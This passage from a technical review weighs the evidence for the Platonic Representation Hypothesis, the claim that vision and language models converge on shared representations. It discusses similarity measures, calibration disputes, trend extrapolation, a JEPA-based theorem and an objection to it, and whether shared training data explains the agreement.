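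The result depends on which representations are compared and how their similarity is measured. Huh and colleagues found no strong sign of alignment when they used only the language model's state at the last token. With CKA, they found only a "very weak trend". They then tried a version of CKA that counts only inputs that are neighbours in both models, and the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

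Choosing a measure after another has given disappointing results makes false positives more likely, but later work has reproduced the rise in neighbour overlap on the same 1,024 inputs. The first premise is therefore well supported for neighbour overlap at this scale, but less clear for measures that use all the distances.

### Does the rise come from size or layer choice?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on 204 pairs of models and calibrated each pair's highest score against shuffled inputs. They then correlated each measure with the language models' capability ranking.

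| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA is compatible with the "very weak trend" that Huh and colleagues reported, because a correlation measures how regular a rise is, not how steep.

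Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears, but a correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence for that. The 204 pairs contain only twelve language models. For twelve independent points, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95 percent interval of about −0.17 to 0.81, which is compatible with either no trend or a fairly strong one.

Shi and colleagues object to the calibration itself. The threshold for a maximum can come from a different layer than the score, as the discussion of layer choice explained. The table shows the trends with model size that they measured in four model families.

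| Family | Parameters | Trend in highest CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

It seems unlikely that larger LLaMA models have less in common with vision models than smaller ones do. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layers in advance, calibration left the sign of the CKA trend unchanged in all four families, which suggests that the reversal comes from the procedure.

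They also used the raw scores and the effective dimensions of the individual models to predict which of two language models would have the higher calibrated score. This gave a definite prediction in 352 of 357 comparisons within Pythia and in 30 of 34 that involved the largest OpenLLaMA model. All of these predictions were correct.

Still, the evidence for a global trend is thin. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA results cover only three model sizes each. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so even a perfect trend has a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. Width, depth and parameter count also grow together in these families, so the data can't separate their effects. Clipping extreme activations can also reverse a trend at fixed layers, for both neighbour overlap and CKA.

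Chance agreement and the search over layers do not explain the rise in neighbour overlap, because the baseline for neighbour overlap is the same for every layer. Kutlu found that larger BLOOM models respond more consistently to different captions, and size could still contribute to the rise in this way. It is not yet known whether CKA rises for reasons other than size.

### Does the trend continue?

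Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, from the BLOOMZ family to recent releases, with the original 1,024 inputs and k = 10. They fitted a straight line to the models from the 2024 study to predict neighbour overlap with DINOv2 from benchmark results. They then checked how well the line predicted the overlap of newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original models, on at least one benchmark.

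The check used R², which compares the line's squared errors with those from always guessing the newer models' average. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means that guessing the average does better. R² was 0.30 for HellaSwag and 0.49 for Wikitext, a test of text prediction, so the trend partly continued. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, so the line's squared errors were 1.6 to 2.75 times those from guessing the average.

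Additional training for chat or reasoning might have weakened the relationship between benchmark results and representations, so Koepke and colleagues repeated the check on newer models without such training. The predictions were even worse. The levelling-off also appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

These results rule out a simple extension of the old trend line, but they don't show that alignment has stopped rising. R² can be negative when overlap is still rising, but more slowly than before. A straight line is also a demanding prediction for mathematics, where Huh and colleagues had already found a jump. The hypothesis concerns models of the world's statistics, so skill at predicting text is arguably the more relevant measure, and the trend did best on it. But HellaSwag is close to its ceiling for recent models, and with calibrated CKA or RSA, even the HellaSwag and Wikitext trends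 did not carry over.

Another set of measurements suggests that alignment grows slowly with model size. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) used the same Wikipedia test with a mid-sized DINOv2. The Qwen2.5 language models scored 0.125 with 3 billion parameters, 0.118 with 7 billion and 0.154 with 72 billion. The 24-fold increase in size added about 0.3 shared neighbours out of ten.

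The vision model may be the bottleneck. Koepke and colleagues kept the vision model fixed and left growing both models together to future work. Gröger and colleagues compared video models with language models and saw a clear trend in neighbour overlap only for the two largest video models. Koepke and colleagues found a slight rise with language-model strength for video and almost none for audio, where the captions are very short.

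### Is it the right kind of sameness?

Huh and colleagues write that larger vision and language models "measure distance between datapoints in a more and more alike way". Their main evidence is a coarse test of shared neighbours. As earlier sections showed, shared neighbours do not imply shared distances, so this evidence supports a weaker claim than the one quoted.

The models agree about more than neighbours. Balestriero and LeCun report a demanding test of the overall layout, using a method that Schnaus and colleagues published in 2026. The method takes images and captions with no information about which belong together. It groups each set into clusters, matches the clusters by their distances within each model, and refines the match into a rotation. This can work only if the two layouts resemble each other.

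Balestriero and LeCun fitted the rotation between DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B using images from one half of a COCO training set and captions from the other half, then tested it on 40,504 new pairs. On average, 1.8 percent of the candidates, or about 730, were closer than the true match, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The two models share enough of their overall layout for the rotation to find the right region, but much less of the detail needed to identify the true match.

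### From co-occurrence to a shared world

Even perfect agreement would leave the question of its cause. Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the cause is the world. They imagine a world of discrete events, each of which produces exactly one image and one sentence. A contrastive learner tries to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. At its optimum, the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the events:

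PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Images and sentences each correspond one to one with events, so they have the same probabilities, and both learners arrive at the same inner products.

However, the probabilities are those of the training data. Suppose that dogs and beaches each occur in 10 percent of scenes, independently, so that they occur together in 1 percent. The true PMI is log 1 = 0. If photographers and writers both like dogs on beaches and record them in 4 percent of cases, while the separate frequencies of dogs and beaches stay the same, the PMI in both kinds of data is log 4 = 1.39. An image model and a text model would then learn the same PMI, but it would be higher than the true value.

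Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on colours. They measured how often pairs of colours occur near each other in small photographs, and how far apart two text models place 20 colour words. Both measures gave arrangements of colours that looked roughly like a standard map of human colour perception. This is evidence for a common source that does not depend on captions. But people with human colour vision wrote the text, so the source could be human perception as well as the physical world.

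### A theorem about training pairs

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the hypothesis is now a theorem for one class of models, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs that it should represent alike, called positive pairs. A further condition stops it from giving every input the same representation.

The theorem assumes a finite number of world states z with probabilities p(z). Every state has its own image and its own caption, and no two states share either. Let π(z, z′) be the probability that a positive pair joins states z and z′. In the version with a full proof, a model f with k outputs minimises the average of

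‖f(z) − f(z′)‖²

over positive pairs, on the condition that its outputs average zero, have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The proof has three steps:

1. Images and captions are only different labels for the states. If π is the same for both, the two models face the same training problem.
2. The solution comes from the matrix K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z)p(z′)). Leaving out the constant solution, the best outputs are the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each divided by √p(z).
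3. If the k-th of these eigenvalues is larger than the next one, the solution is unique up to a rotation or reflection. The image model and the text model therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection.

A simple example has four equally likely states: a running dog, a sleeping dog, a moving bus and a parked bus. Positive pairs match a state with itself half the time and with the other state of the same kind the rest of the time. A model with one output does best by giving both dogs +1 and both buses −1, or the reverse. An image model and a text model trained separately on such pairs must both learn to separate dogs from buses.

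Balestriero and LeCun call a positive pair "good views" if it consists of two observations of related states, such as two captions of one photograph. They call two altered copies of a single observation, such as two crops of one photograph, "bad views". Bad views share accidental features like wording or camera angle, so a model may use some of its outputs to encode these features, and no rotation can match those outputs across modalities. Balestriero and LeCun also show that next-token prediction has a similar mathematical form, in which a passage and its continuation are a pair of bad views. Their proof does not establish that next-token prediction leads to poorer alignment, so they present this as a prediction to test.

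### An objection to the theorem

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that two observations of one scene, the obvious example of a good view, pair each state only with itself. K is then the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal, so the solution is no longer unique. In the example with dogs and buses, the image model could separate dogs from buses while the text model separates moving things from still ones. Both models would minimise the training loss, but their outputs would have zero correlation.

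Li shows that this holds whenever the model has too few outputs to represent every difference between states. With 60 states and eight outputs, the set of perfect solutions has 436 dimensions, and rotations of one solution account for only 28 of them.

The theorem is still correct, because its formal statement allows pairs that join different states. For such pairs, it needs a relation between scenes that is the same for images and text, with a gap between the eigenvalues. Li argues that the experiments don't establish that such a relation exists. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that no experiment meets the conditions exactly and that real images and captions lose information. This loss can make the eigenvalues unequal again, which may restore a unique solution within each modality. But images and captions lose different information, so the two solutions need not match.

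### What the experiments with good views show

The experiments are informative even without the theorem. Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders of the same size on the same captions from Flickr, a collection with five captions per photograph, and changed only the objective. They compared each encoder with a separately trained image JEPA. Neighbour overlap was 0.062 with good views, 0.047 with bad views and 0.042 with next-token prediction, against a chance level of 0.010. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph at once raised its score only to 0.043, so the extra information did not explain the higher score with good views.

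They then trained encoders with 109 million parameters on texts that accompany 940 million web images. The table shows the neighbour overlap with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia inputs.

| Text model | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Good-view JEPA | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 0.111 |
| Bad-view JEPA, same texts | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |

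The good-view figure is an average of three training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting for one part of the objective, reached only 0.121, and including it lowers the average to 0.168.

The comparison with large language models has a further weakness, because an image captioner that uses CLIP to process images generated two of the three texts for each image. The texts therefore contain information from a model trained on images and captions together. In a smaller test without the captioner, good views scored 0.060 instead of 0.107. The captioner does not affect the comparison between objectives, since all three encoders trained on the same texts. But Balestriero and LeCun tuned the training settings only for good views, which may have widened the gap between objectives.

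Some of the gain may also come from ignoring wording. On the Flickr captions, the scene explained 80% of the good-view representation, compared with 61% for next-token prediction. This fraction is close to the reliability that Kutlu measured. The good-view encoder's lead over Qwen2.5-72B could shrink if researchers averaged several captions per image, as MiniLM-L6 lost its lead after Kutlu's correction.

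A test on video clips shows the influence of shared training choices more directly. DINOv2, which learns from crops of single images, agreed more with a new image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames of the same clip (0.132). The researchers expected this, because the theory ties alignment to similar positive pairs. The result also means that two models can agree partly because their training was similar.

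Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that objectives affect only how fast models converge. Huh and colleagues said in 2024 that scale may be enough to produce convergence, even if it is not an efficient way to do so. In the experiments, every objective scored above chance and improved with more data, which is consistent with this reply but equally consistent with different objectives levelling off at different points.

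### Shared data as a rival cause

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes vision and language models as trained on "massive but disjoint corpora", which would make their agreement striking. The corpora are disjoint in that one contains images and the other text, but they can still cover the same subjects in similar proportions, because people tend to photograph and write about the same things. Koepke and colleagues therefore expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories.

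Usama and Chang go further for language models, arguing that the similarity that remains after training comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics. Their comparison with untrained networks supports the claim about architecture, but it can't establish the claim about data because they did not compare models trained on deliberately different data.

Other results limit what shared data can explain. DINOv2 agrees with language models although it never trained on captions, so agreement does not require training on the same image–caption pairs. CLIP, which did train on such pairs, agrees with language models more closely, and its agreement falls after further training to classify photographs, so paired data seems to raise the score. The Flickr experiment also shows that the objective matters when the data stay the same.

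None of this shows whether models agree because they learn about the world or because they learn from the selection of it that people record. Researchers could test this directly by training image and text models on collections whose subjects overlap to different degrees, then comparing the models on a common test set. For example, the images could show dogs mostly on beaches while the texts describe them mostly in cities. If agreement rose and fell with the overlap, the data would be the better explanation. The case for learning about the world would be stronger if the models still agreed despite large differences in selection. Without such a test, the fifth premise is the least supported of the five.

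### What each side concludes

Huh and colleagues expect models to converge on a shared model of reality, partly because large networks tend towards simple solutions. They acknowledge that models can't converge on information that only one modality contains, and that narrow systems may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also mention that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may push models in the same direction.

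Some researchers consider the matter largely settled. Balestriero and LeCun write that, with JEPAs, the hypothesis is "no longer a hypothesis but a theorem and a tool", and that better positive pairs are the way to improve alignment. Trask believes *Plato's Key* validated the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* concludes that vision and language models converge on a common semantic ground that reflects human judgments.

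Gröger and colleagues say their results refine the hypothesis rather than refute it. They call their version, which is limited to local neighbourhoods, "Aristotelian". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* extends the agreement to global relations between inputs. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question.

Koepke and colleagues find that vision and language models share coarse meaning but not a representation. They describe the models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, borrowing the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as one kind of animal perceives it. Li takes no position on the hypothesis as a whole. He accepts the good-view experiments as evidence that the choice of training pairs affects alignment, but denies that they test the theorem.
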